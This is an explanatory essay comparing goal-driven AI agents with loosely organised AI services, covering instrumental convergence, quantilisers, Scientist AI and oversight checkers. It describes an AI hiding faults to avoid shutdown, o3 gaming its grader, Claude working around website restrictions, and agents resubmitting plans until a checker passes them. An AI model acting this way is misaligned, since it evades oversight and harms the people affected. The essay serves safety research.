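*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a more detailed version of a world without dominant agents. It argues that people value AI for the tasks it performs, and that separate services could eventually perform all of those tasks at a superhuman level, including the task of developing new services. Together, the services would be as general as any single superintelligent agent, although most would have narrow tasks with a clear end.

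Translation is Drexler's main example. A superb translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and engineering, but it would use this only to turn one text into another. Making it better at translating wouldn't give it broader goals. If developers take the cost of computation into account, stronger optimisation removes whatever the task doesn't need.

Drexler's model includes agents as one class of product. He expects developers to build fully general agents eventually unless someone prevents it, because so many people want to. He argues that these agents would arrive after superhuman services and would offer little that the services didn't. He also accepts that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents.

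The missing line causes most trouble with services that coordinate other services, which Drexler's model includes. At the port, a coordinator might decide every hour which forecasts to request, which cranes to move and which ships to delay. If it did this for years and learned from the results, it would plan, adapt and compare outcomes much as an agent does. Drexler recognises that agent-like behaviour could also emerge from interactions among services, and calls for more research on how to avoid it. The proposal may therefore confine goal-directedness to a few coordinating parts without removing it.

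*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) treats the ideas in Drexler's report as important but many of its conclusions as doubtful. Four years after the report, Drexler judged that its general model still fitted AI development quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. A single language model can translate, forecast and write code, so services no longer need separate specialised systems, though each service can still have its own limited task.

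### Defence without long-term goals

Loosely organised systems could last only if goal-driven ones didn't take their resources. A commenter on Shah's essays on goal-directedness guessed that agents without a primary goal could be good at defending against agents with one, especially if they came first and could stop the others from gaining power. Drexler similarly suggests that AI security services could constrain later agents, even superintelligent ones.

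At the port, one service could check every payment, another could look for unusual commands to the cranes, and a third could test the first two for weaknesses. None would need to plan a year ahead. The human immune system works a little like this. It fights germs it has never encountered, although no part of it has a strategy for keeping the person alive.

A defender needs flexibility because a goal-driven attacker will look for cases the defences don't cover, so fixed rules would soon fail. The defence would also have to be in place across most of the economy, since an attacker turned away by one port could look for a less careful one. So the suggestion is plausible for adaptive systems with short-term tasks and a head start, but much less so for simple systems that have to catch up.

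### How a tool becomes an agent

The case against lasting coexistence starts from the small difference between a planning tool and an agent. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explains that both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but the tool only displays that action while the agent carries it out.

If the steps are that easy to separate, joining them is easy too. AISafety.info's *AI may pursue goals* describes a simple way to do it: tell a planning tool to keep coming up with actions that would make a goal more likely, and to execute them. The port could do this by connecting its crane planner directly to the cranes, using a short program that sends each plan to the machinery, reports what happened and asks for the next plan. Any improvement in planning tools would then automatically improve the agents built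 from them.

A tool might even recommend the change. According to *Tools want to become agents*, the best plan for reaching a goal makes the best use of the available resources, and one of the most useful is the AI itself. Suppose the port's managers ask for the cheapest way to clear a backlog. Typing each of the planner's instructions into the crane controls will be slower than letting the planner control the cranes. The planner could put the faster plan at the top of its list without any desire for control, though the managers would still have to agree.

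### Why agents might outperform tools

Gwern argues that the managers will usually agree, because a human check takes up a larger share of the total time as the AI gets faster. Suppose the port's planner takes 50 minutes to produce a schedule and a manager takes 10 minutes to check it. Removing the check saves a sixth of the time. If a better planner needs only 1 minute, removing the check cuts the total from 11 minutes to 1.

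The check may also become less useful. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among the program's suggestions. According to Gwern, from around 2007 players increasingly won by exploiting the opposing human's mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square.

Gwern adds that agents should be better than tools even at answering questions. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem. It can also behave like a tool by taking no outside action, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. Gwern concludes that a world relying on tools is highly unstable, though law, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents.

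This last argument holds only if the agent has learned when not to act, and buyers would have to trust that it had. It also leaves out the cost of abilities that a job doesn't need, so an agent that can do everything a tool does may still be the worse purchase. The port could use a general agent to translate customs forms, but a small translation model might do the job just as well for a hundredth of the price.

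The argument from speed also has limits. Drexler distinguishes tactical decisions, where a fast response can be decisive, from strategic ones, where the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people have time to evaluate advice. The port gains a lot by letting software move the cranes without asking, but almost nothing by letting it decide overnight whether to build a new terminal. The chess example supports Gwern most strongly for work like chess, where the aim is fixed and the result of each game soon shows who played better.

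Another reply to Gwern is that tools and agents specialise more than they compete. On this view, training very large models to predict existing data is an efficient way to produce intelligence, and agents can then draw on those models. The port's crane agent would still be mainly a planner that answers one request at a time, with a thin layer of software running it in a loop to supply the persistence. The managers could switch off the loop and use the planner as a tool again. Tight goal pursuit and loose organisation would then coexist within one system, even if customers used agents for everything.

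That reply is convincing for systems that get their goals from their instructions. It would fail if training gave the model itself lasting goals. Training can at least produce tendencies that appear across many tasks, as o3's growing sensitivity to what its grader rewards shows.

Both sides accept that someone will build strong agents. AISafety.info expects some people to build them out of curiosity or to create a new species, even if most AIs remain tools. The two sides disagree about how much work will be left for other kinds of AI system.

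### Would pseudo-agents be only a first generation?

One reply to Grace is that pseudo-agents are possible, but would be only the first advanced AI systems, the ones that people build. More powerful systems would come from AIs that rewrite themselves many times in quick succession. Such an AI would stop only when it saw nothing more to gain by a quick change. By then it would look coherent to itself and, since it would be smarter than people, to them too. Grace's example of an agent that repairs one inconsistency and leaves another would describe only one of these many rewrites.

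The reply explicitly depends on how quickly systems change. If pseudo-agents gradually build other pseudo-agents and customers choose among the results, trust and reliability will influence each generation and may favour less agency. The port, for example, would not buy a crane system that nobody had tested since it rewrote itself overnight.

Even if systems can rewrite themselves quickly, the conclusion doesn't fully follow. A system may stop changing because it can't detect its remaining flaws, and some systems, such as Grace's house-tidying machine, would never start rewriting themselves. One self-improving AI could therefore exist alongside millions of ordinary services, which would last as long as the AI left them alone or people could protect them.

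### A model of two populations

A simple model shows what it would take for one kind of system to displace the other. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Let *x* be the share of AI systems that are tightly goal-driven, and let the rest be loosely organised. In each cycle, owners copy the systems that serve them well and retire others. If goal-driven systems have an advantage of *s*, their share after one cycle is:

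new *x* = *x*(1 + *s*) / (1 + *sx*)

For instance, a 10% advantage raises a 20% share to 0.22/1.02, or about 21.6%. The table compares a constant 10% advantage with one that shrinks as goal-driven systems become more common, following *s* = 0.1 − 0.2*x*. Goal-driven systems start with a 1% share in both cases.

| Cycles | Share with a constant advantage | Share with a shrinking advantage |
|---|---|---|
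| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 24 | 9% | 8% |
| 48 | 49% | 28% |
| 96 | 99% | 48% |

With the constant advantage, goal-driven systems reach half the population after about 48 cycles and eventually make up nearly all of it, whereas with the shrinking advantage their share settles at half. If it rose above half, *s* would become negative and the share would fall back. The two cases look almost the same for the first 24 cycles, so a rapid early rise in the number of goal-driven systems is weak evidence that they will take over.

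The real world would resemble the constant case if the advantage came from something useful almost everywhere, no matter how many others had it. Saving the time people spend on checking might be an example. The real world would resemble the shrinking case if owners gave agents the most suitable jobs first, so that each later job offered less benefit. The advantage would also shrink if agents crowded each other, as when ten shipping agents compete for one berth, if the public tightened the rules after each accident, or if defences improved as attacks became more common.

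The advantage of goal-driven systems could also grow as they become more common. A financial firm that keeps a person in the loop loses little if its rivals do the same, but may lose a lot if most of them trade in milliseconds. Suppose the advantage is *s* = −0.05 + 0.2*x*, where *x* is the goal-driven share of the population. Goal-driven systems then die out if they start below 25% and take over if they start above it. In that case, an early decision by regulators or large buyers could determine the outcome.

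The length of a cycle matters as much as the size of the advantage. 48 cycles take 12 years if owners replace their systems once a quarter, but less than a year if they replace them weekly. The model also gives every system equal weight, so it would not show whether a single agent controlled more money than all the services combined.

### Competition needs competitors

The model assumes a population of separate systems, and Goertzel doubts that the future will contain one. In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, he says that Omohundro's argument about AI drives holds for many distinct AIs competing for resources but fails for other arrangements. His alternative is a "mindplex", a network of minds that are less individual than people but not completely merged. Both the network and its members would be self-aware.

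Goertzel's point is only partly right as an objection to Omohundro, since an agent can have a reason to protect its goals even without rivals. But it does apply to the claim that goal-driven systems will displace the rest, because displacement by competition requires separate competitors, some of which lose. In a mindplex, a loosely organised part could survive because it was useful to the whole network, just as a person's habits survive alongside their plans.

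Ownership also weakens the comparison with natural selection. Grace notes that AI systems will probably belong to people or companies, who will receive the income from their work. Earning more for the port doesn't give an agent the means to copy itself. The port's managers decide which agents to copy, and they may value predictability over profit. This protection would disappear if AI systems came to control their own money and computers.

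### The mix of systems in 2025

Staufer and colleagues documented 30 prominent AI agents as of the end of 2025. They rated each agent's autonomy by the user's role, using the scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. At level 1 the user directs the work and makes the decisions, and at level 5 the user only observes.

| Type of agent | Number | Typical autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | Levels 1–3 for assistants built mainly around chat |
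| Browser agents | 5 | Levels 4–5 |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | Levels 1–2 while people design them, often 3–5 once in use |

The two styles of work already coexist within one product, and users choose between them with each request. An ordinary chat is at level 1 of the scale, while a "deep research" request in the same application can reach levels 3 to 5. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that developers can decide how autonomous an agent is separately from how capable it is, and illustrates this by describing how the same agent could handle the same request at all five levels.

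The *Index* can't show what share of all AI systems are agents. It excludes systems below a minimum level of autonomy, such as simple translators and image generators, and it counts products without measuring how much people use them. Autonomy also differs from goal-directedness. A business agent that sorts every incoming email without supervision may rate level 5 and still follow instructions as narrow as the rulebook that kept a room at 68 degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of how researchers classify these systems, concludes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. That is consistent with the high ratings in the *Index* if level 5 describes autonomy within a single task, after which the agent waits for another.

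*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found much tighter limits on the agents companies build. It draws on a survey of the builders of 86 systems in use or in pilot trials, and on interviews with 20 teams, conducted between April and November 2025. Of the builders who gave a figure, 68% said their agent took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than 5. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, people had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get insurers' approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It decides how to do each task but can't change the order or the aim. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated test environment.

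Pan and colleagues warn against treating these percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is, because they recruited many participants through their professional networks and the field is changing quickly. Agents can now do longer tasks, so the typical number of steps has probably risen. The teams' reasons for limiting their agents may change more slowly than the numbers. They deliberately gave up some capability to keep their agents controllable, and research prototypes ran for many more steps than the agents in use.

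Those reasons support both sides. Reliability was the biggest difficulty in development, so companies might loosen the limits once models make fewer mistakes, as Gwern's argument implies. Among builders who had compared their agent with ordinary software or human workers, 83% preferred the agent, though the sample is skewed towards agents because these builders had already chosen to deploy one. But Pan and colleagues think human oversight could remain a deliberate part of the design even after the technology improves. If companies reduced oversight once their agents became highly reliable, that would be good evidence for Gwern's argument.

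There is less evidence about groups of agents. Of the 22 builders who reported how many models their system used, 59% combined several. Some sent easy subtasks to a cheap model and hard ones to a better model, or joined a speech model to a language model. Others kept old models running because a newer one would break their existing set-up, which suggests that replacement can be slow even when a better system is available. Combining models in this way doesn't make a team of agents, since a speech model has no task beyond producing speech. Only about 8% of the deployed agents mainly served other software, and Staufer and colleagues found that 6 of their 30 products supported a common protocol for communication between agents. In 2025, then, most of these agents worked for people and interacted little with other agents.

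Nearly all of the 30 products also relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, so they were less separate than 30 different products might seem. If one developer trained its next model to pursue goals more persistently, many products could change within weeks, even if none had lost customers to a rival.

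## Which kind is safer, and at what cost?

If developers can make many products more persistent by retraining one model, it matters whether persistence makes AI more dangerous. Neither tight nor loose organisation is safer in every respect. Tight organisation makes a system better at pursuing whatever goals it has, including bad ones. Loose organisation limits the damage a single bad goal can do, but makes the system harder to understand and correct. Researchers have proposed several designs in between, and each gives up some usefulness or certainty.

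### Two ways to run a river

Suppose a river authority wants AI to operate the gates on four dams above a town. It could choose a tightly goal-driven system that plans everything around minimising flood damage in the town. Or it could choose a loosely organised system, made up of routines that each learned a separate job, such as forecasting rain, supplying farmers or generating electricity when prices are high. The table compares the two kinds, assuming they are equally capable.

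| | Tightly goal-driven system | Loosely organised system |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking power | Has a reason to gain any power that serves its goals | Has no overall aim that power would serve, though single routines may gather resources |
| Accepting correction | May resist, unless its goals include accepting correction | Unlikely to plan resistance, but correcting one routine may leave the others unchanged |
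| Predictability | Its aims are predictable if people know its goals, but its methods may not be | Predictable in familiar conditions, less so in new ones |
| Accidents | Few lapses, but possible harm to anything its goals leave out | More lapses, and clashes between routines |
| Ease of checking | Easy if the system stores its goals explicitly, hard if people must infer them | Hard, because no single part explains the behaviour |
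| Usefulness | Greatest for long tasks in changing conditions | Greatest for familiar work |

### From flood control to resisting shutdown

The main safety argument against tightly goal-driven systems starts from instrumental convergence. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini give the example of an AI that proves mathematical theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers, so it has a reason to want it even though its goal has nothing to do with wealth.

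The goal-driven dam system is in a similar position. Suppose it predicts that floods will do €4 million of damage to the town each year if it runs the gates, and €10 million if the authority switches it off and returns to manual control. A shutdown would add €6 million a year to the damage it is meant to reduce, so it has a reason to hide its faults from the engineers. If owning the farmland upstream would let it flood fields instead of streets and cut the town's damage to €1 million, it also has a reason to acquire that land. The farmers' losses don't count because its goal covers only the town.

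A more modest goal weakens these reasons but doesn't remove them. A system that only has to keep the town dry until Christmas has no use for a fifty-year land programme, but a shutdown in October would still make it more likely to fail.

A motive is dangerous only if the system can act on it. Bales and colleagues suggest that AI systems might gain power through superior abilities or through many copies working together. People might also give them power because they are useful, as armed forces might with drones and the river authority did with its dams.

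The argument supports some intermediate goals better than others. Bales and colleagues cite Salib's objection that an AI may be unable to control the goals of an improved successor, and so may have reason not to improve itself. They also repeat Goertzel's point that what matters is which goals future systems are likely to have.

### Does useful power lead to catastrophe?

Thorstad's critique of instrumental convergence separates three claims:

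- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would help agents with a wide range of goals to achieve them.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: these agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The case for existential risk depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is much harder to establish than Goal Realization. More money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Similarly, the dam system might benefit from controlling every river in the country, and even ask for that control, yet be unwilling to overthrow a government to get it.

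A common defence of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that developers will deploy misaligned systems, whose goals people don't want, and that these systems will seize power. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. A dangerous system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humanity, or value something else so much that enough of it would outweigh that harm. If a system counts human disempowerment as a loss of 1,000 and each town it protects as a gain of 1, it will choose to disempower humanity when doing so lets it protect more than 1,000 towns.

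Training sometimes produces the wrong goals. An agent that scored points for having few dry tomatoes in view learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad thinks examples like this come from systems too simple to be much evidence about a superintelligence. He told GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

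That answer shows that the model understood the problem with the plan, but not that this understanding would control its actions. The late checkpoint of o3 could presumably have explained why promises matter, but it usually broke its promise when it believed its grader rewarded completion. Thorstad has a stronger argument when he points out that no known case of a goal generalising badly is close to the scale the catastrophe argument needs.

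Other defences are mathematical, and Thorstad concentrates on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). It shows that, for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does better by keeping more options open. In a simplified version, an agent can end up shut down or in any of four other states. If every ranking of the five states is equally likely, shutdown comes top in only 20% of rankings, so the agent has a reason to avoid it in the other 80%.

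Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it can do only harmless things, such as counting sheep. With 20 Dreamland states and the same four alternatives, a Dreamland state comes top in about 83% of rankings. If most agents would choose Dreamland, developers have an easy way to make them safe. If a sensible agent would instead see that the Dreamland states are much alike, counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and the original argument about shutdown fails too.

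The theorem also leaves out how agents acquire their values. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her would choose robbery if the values they place on those two acts were swapped, and there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. Thorstad argues that neither fact makes a decent person likely to have become a robber, because upbringing doesn't pick values at random.

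These objections count against the claim that almost any goal leads to catastrophe, but they don't show that the systems developers build will be safe. The bank example also relies on an agent with several values that restrain one another. A tightly goal-driven system could have such values and apply them more consistently than a person does, but a system whose only goal is a dry town has nothing to weigh against taking the farmland. Much of the danger therefore comes from narrow goals, and tight organisation makes that narrowness matter more.

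### The advantages of an explicit goal

If a system stores its goal explicitly and the goal governs its behaviour, engineers can inspect the goal before they switch the system on. At the river authority, somebody might notice that the goal leaves out the farmers, and the engineers could correct one goal instead of retraining many routines. Current language models store no explicit final goal, so they don't offer this advantage.

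The goal could itself be to remain under human direction. A commenter on Shah's essay *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* notes that an AI whose goal is for people to get what they want has a reason to leave its off switch working. Suppose the dam system sees an 80% chance that opening a gate tonight would save €5 million, and a 20% chance that it would cost €10 million because there are campers downstream. Opening the gate is worth €2 million on average. If an engineer knows whether the campers are there and can stop the system when they are, the average rises to €4 million, so the system achieves its own goal better when the engineer can overrule it.

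The advantage disappears if the system knows more than the engineer, or wrongly believes that it does. Shah adds that an AI like this has to work out people's preferences from their behaviour. If it gets them wrong, it will learn some other goal, which could be catastrophic.

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, also recommend stable goal hierarchies as one of their safety measures, although Goertzel has often defended more open-ended minds. They were comparing explicit goals with human motivation, which they considered a risky model for a powerful AI because people are not consistently ethical and often abuse power when nobody oversees them. It is also hard to predict how human-like motives would change in a mind that could outwit everyone else.

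Goertzel and Pitt therefore suggest giving an AI one or more top goals and letting it work out the subgoals. The dam system might have top goals of protecting people and supplying water, and derive the subgoal of lowering the reservoirs before the spring thaw. To keep a top goal stable, designers could connect it to a network of related ideas instead of a single measurement. For example, they could connect protecting people to injuries, evacuations and campers as well as flood damage. The system should also recognise when its goals conflict and balance them, so that it doesn't swing from one to another.

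Goertzel and Pitt want explicit goals to govern a significant share of the system's activity, but not necessarily all of it. Their OpenCog design also allows spontaneous activity, which the system could check for likely harm to its goals. They accept that explicit goals guarantee nothing, because other processes in the system might override them. They also consider the objection that human brains are at least known to support moderately ethical behaviour, while nobody knows how engineered goal systems would behave. Language models have since strengthened that objection, because they learn a good deal about human morality from text without any explicit goal system.

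### Why vague goals don't make a lion safe

A loosely organised system is less likely to push one mistaken aim to an extreme. If the routine that generates electricity puts too much weight on income, it will release water at bad times, but the routine that supplies farmers will still work against this, and no part of the system will search the whole world for ways to sell more electricity.

One reply to this reassurance is that a lion also has vague and complicated goals but is still dangerous, and a cleverer lion would not necessarily be kinder. People would be safe with it only if they could control what it wants or predict what it will do.

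The lion example shows that vague goals don't prevent serious harm, but it is less useful for comparing vague goals with tight ones. Lions kill people at close range, but they have never organised to stop people from building fences, and people have driven them out of most of their former habitat. A quarrelling government is a closer comparison for a highly capable system, because it can still collect taxes and raise an army even though its ministers may block and reverse one another's policies.

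Drift is a more ordinary danger. In a run of dry years, every routine at the dams gets better results when the reservoirs are fuller, because farmers receive more water and the turbines more pressure. If the usual level rises by two percentage points a year, it will go from 60% of capacity to 80% in ten years. That would halve the space left for floodwater, and a wet spring could flood the town. This would be the kind of accident-like failure that Hägele and colleagues expect from incoherent AI.

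Engineers who read the instructions for each routine might find nothing wrong, because no routine is instructed to keep the reservoirs so full. A good flood-control planner would notice the shrinking space for floodwater much sooner. Correcting the drift could also take several attempts, because if the engineers reset only the gate routine, the electricity routine might gradually raise the water level again. They would do better to set a limit on the water level itself and check the level every week.

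### Systems that don't optimise one goal

Shah argues that a superintelligent system need not choose its actions by searching for the best consequences. He expects goal-directed systems by default because they are economically efficient, but thinks their safety problems justify looking for alternatives.

One alternative is a system that takes instructions in ordinary language and interprets them with common sense. If the authority told it to keep a reservoir low, it wouldn't lock the engineers out to stop them changing the instruction, because it would understand that nobody wanted that. Another is Drexler's network of services, in which one service could spend an hour planning how to manage the river, and another could carry out the next step and leave notes for the next one.

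Shah would prefer common sense to be part of how a system reasons. He doesn't want developers to have the system maximise a score for sensible obedience, because a slight error in the score could then be dangerous. He doesn't claim to know how to build the kind of system he prefers, but he says nobody knows enough to rule it out.

The commenter who wrote the longest reply thinks this approach has three drawbacks. It gives up an existing body of theory about goal-directed agents, which might one day let researchers prove that a design is safe. It also gives up the efficiency that goal-directed agents have without extra work. And designs that keep people in charge inherit human weaknesses, such as being open to manipulation and failing to cooperate.

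Shah agrees that the lack of a theory is the biggest drawback of his approach, because it leaves researchers more confused about such systems. He replies that a risk of catastrophe is inefficient too. If a goal-driven dam system saves an extra €2 million a year but has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a €5 billion disaster, its expected loss from disasters is €5 million a year, more than it saves. Buyers may still choose it if they underestimate the risk. Shah also doubts that goal-directed agents escape human weaknesses, because their goals must come from people. The commenter suggests that the goals could come from an idealised version of people instead, and remains about equally pessimistic about both approaches.

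Language-model agents have come closest to the common-sense option, since they take ordinary instructions and usually interpret them sensibly. But Claude's common sense failed in situations where safety depended on it, when the model worked around restrictions on real websites.

### Choosing at random from the best 10%

A quantiliser has a goal but limits how hard it pursues that goal. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the design, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. The system starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those that people would ordinarily take. It ranks them by expected utility and picks one at random from the top share *q*, such as the best 10%.

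Suppose the river authority collects 1,000 plans of the kind human operators ordinarily use, all equally common. The AI ranks them by how much flood damage each is expected to prevent. One plan scores very well but would poison the water supply, causing €100 million of harm that the score leaves out.

| Method of choosing | Chance of the harmful plan | Expected hidden harm |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 1,000 plans at random | 0.1% | €100,000 |
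| One of the best 100 at random | 1% | €1 million |
| One of the best 10 at random | 10% | €10 million |
| Always the highest-scoring plan | 100% | €100 million |

The table assumes the worst case, in which the harmful plan has the highest score. Choosing from the best 10% makes any plan at most 10 times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most 10 times as great. In general:

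expected harm from the quantiliser ≤ expected harm from the base distribution / *q*

A quantiliser gets worse results on average than a maximiser. If the best 100 plans would save between €6 million and €8 million, with the savings spread evenly, the quantiliser saves about €7 million on average, while a maximiser choosing from the same list saves €8 million. The gap is much larger when people would hardly ever think of the best solution. For the quantiliser to concentrate on plans that an operator would choose once in a million times, *q* would have to be about one in a million, and the guarantee would then allow up to a million times the ordinary harm.

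The guarantee also weakens when the system chooses repeatedly. If it picks a new plan from the best 100 every week, it has about a 41% chance of using the harmful one at least once in a year, compared with 5% for operators who choose from the whole list. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one. It then asks where a trustworthy heap would come from. The operators' past plans may not help in a flood worse than any they have seen. Operators are also tempted to keep lowering *q*, because each reduction seems to improve performance until the system suddenly fails.

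A quantiliser also has no special reason to build successors that quantilise. MIRI answers that handing control to a maximiser would be bizarre by human standards, so the base distribution would give it a very low probability. The handover is therefore unlikely in any one decision, but the risk accumulates over many decisions.

Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the power-seeking results to decision rules other than maximising, including quantilising. Thorstad's objection to counting possible values would also apply to these results. The bound on harm doesn't depend on either argument, but it is only as good as the base distribution.

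Other proposals limit AI systems' ambition in different ways. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* explores agents that have no utility function. Forethought, a research organisation, has proposed risk-averse AI systems. Such a system might prefer a small guaranteed payment to a small chance of gaining enormous power, so it might reveal that it was misaligned if it were paid to do so. A reader objected that cautious systems would give no early warning, because they would rebel only once nobody could stop them. The reply was that a system's admission in return for payment would itself be a warning, without the damage a rebellion would cause.

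### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want the most powerful part of an AI system to have no goals. The central component of their design, Scientist AI, is a Predictor that estimates how likely statements about the world are to be true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how it would work in three stages.

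The first stage separates facts from what people have said. If an engineer writes that a dam is sound, the training data records that she wrote it but leaves open whether it is true. The Predictor can then learn that people lie, plan and want things without learning to do the same itself.

In the second stage, the Predictor learns to give the probabilities that ideal statistical reasoning would derive from the data. Training never rewards it for what happens after a prediction. If it forecasts a flood and a town evacuates, the evacuation has no effect on its training. Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence-invariance, and it rules out the kind of reinforcement learning that gives a system preferences about the future.

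In the third stage, ordinary software puts questions to the Predictor and decides what to do with the answers. Before an action goes ahead, the Predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm if the system acts (*p*₁) and if it does nothing (*p*₀). The software blocks the action if this difference is above a set limit:

excess risk = ln(*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀))

If opening a gate would raise the chance of drowning someone from 1% to 2%, the excess risk is about 0.70. With a limit of 0.5, the gate would stay closed.

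By July 2026, the team had proved that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor if certain assumptions hold. To cause a disaster, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in its training would push it to do so. As a rough example, suppose a disaster requires 20 wrong answers in the same direction, each with an independent 10% chance. The probability of all 20 is then 1 in 10²⁰. But real errors may share a cause, such as a gap in the data, which would make them much more likely to occur together. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the assumption that dangerous Predictors are rare.

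The project is still far from replacing agents. The team has specified what the first stage must achieve but has no finished algorithm for it. The proof covers only dangers from hidden goals in the Predictor, not misuse or honest mistakes, and people could still build the Predictor into a system that pursues goals. A Predictor with no aims also takes no initiative, so the surrounding software must do any planning. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection, to use alongside checks on the whole system.

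### Failing a task instead of breaking a rule

Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* would let the company's models pursue goals but rank those goals below human control. Models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, September 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). The code is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

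Suppose the authority tells an AI to lower a reservoir before a storm, but the only suitable gate belongs to a neighbouring authority. The AI finds the gate's password in an old email. Under Microsoft's rule, it should leave the gate alone and report that it can't finish the task. The engineers can then phone the neighbouring authority. If nobody answers in time, the town may flood because the rule allows no exceptions. Allowing exceptions would have a drawback too, because the AI would have to judge for itself when an emergency justified breaking in.

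Microsoft published the draft before it had shaped any model's training, so there is no evidence of how well the rule works. Training could easily undermine the rule. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a finished task and 0 for an honest failure, but detects only one workaround in five. A model that works around the rules then gains 1 point four times out of five, so the penalty for getting caught must exceed 4 points before honest failure scores better on average.

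### Can one kind check the other?

A goal-driven agent could propose actions while a system without goals of its own checks them, as in Scientist AI. While both kinds exist, each might make up for some of the other's faults. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) questions this arrangement, because if the checker must be as intelligent as the agent, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent at all.

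Checking a plan can be easier than finding one. The dam system might search through millions of timetables for the gates, while the checker has to simulate only the one the system proposes. This works for harms that a simulation can reveal, but less well if the system has information that the checker lacks, for example about a weakness in the simulation.

Tests on current agents have had mixed results. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) examined guardrails that use a model to predict the consequences of an agent's actions. Relying more heavily on the predictions did not steadily improve safety. Blocking actions based on the predictions could provide useful protection, but how much varied between models and environments. It could also reduce the number of tasks that agents completed, and it cost much more to run.

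A checker can reduce useful work by raising false alarms. Suppose the dam system issues 10,000 commands a year, of which 10 are dangerous, and the checker blocks 90% of the dangerous commands and 2% of the harmless ones. It will stop 9 dangerous commands but also about 200 harmless ones, and engineers may start to approve blocked commands without looking closely.

Persistence makes the problem worse. If an agent follows each refusal with a slightly different version of the same dangerous plan, and each version has an independent 10% chance of passing, the plan is more likely than not to get through within seven attempts. A checker for goal-driven systems therefore has to record refusals and call in a person after the first few.

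A goal-driven system could also check a loosely organised one. A monitor whose only goal was to find signs of danger could search for combinations of routines that nobody had thought to test, and would probably have noticed the reservoirs filling up. Its power should be small. If it can only read the sensors and alert an engineer, a mistake in its goal will mostly waste the engineer's time, but letting it operate the gates would put another goal-driven system in charge of the river.
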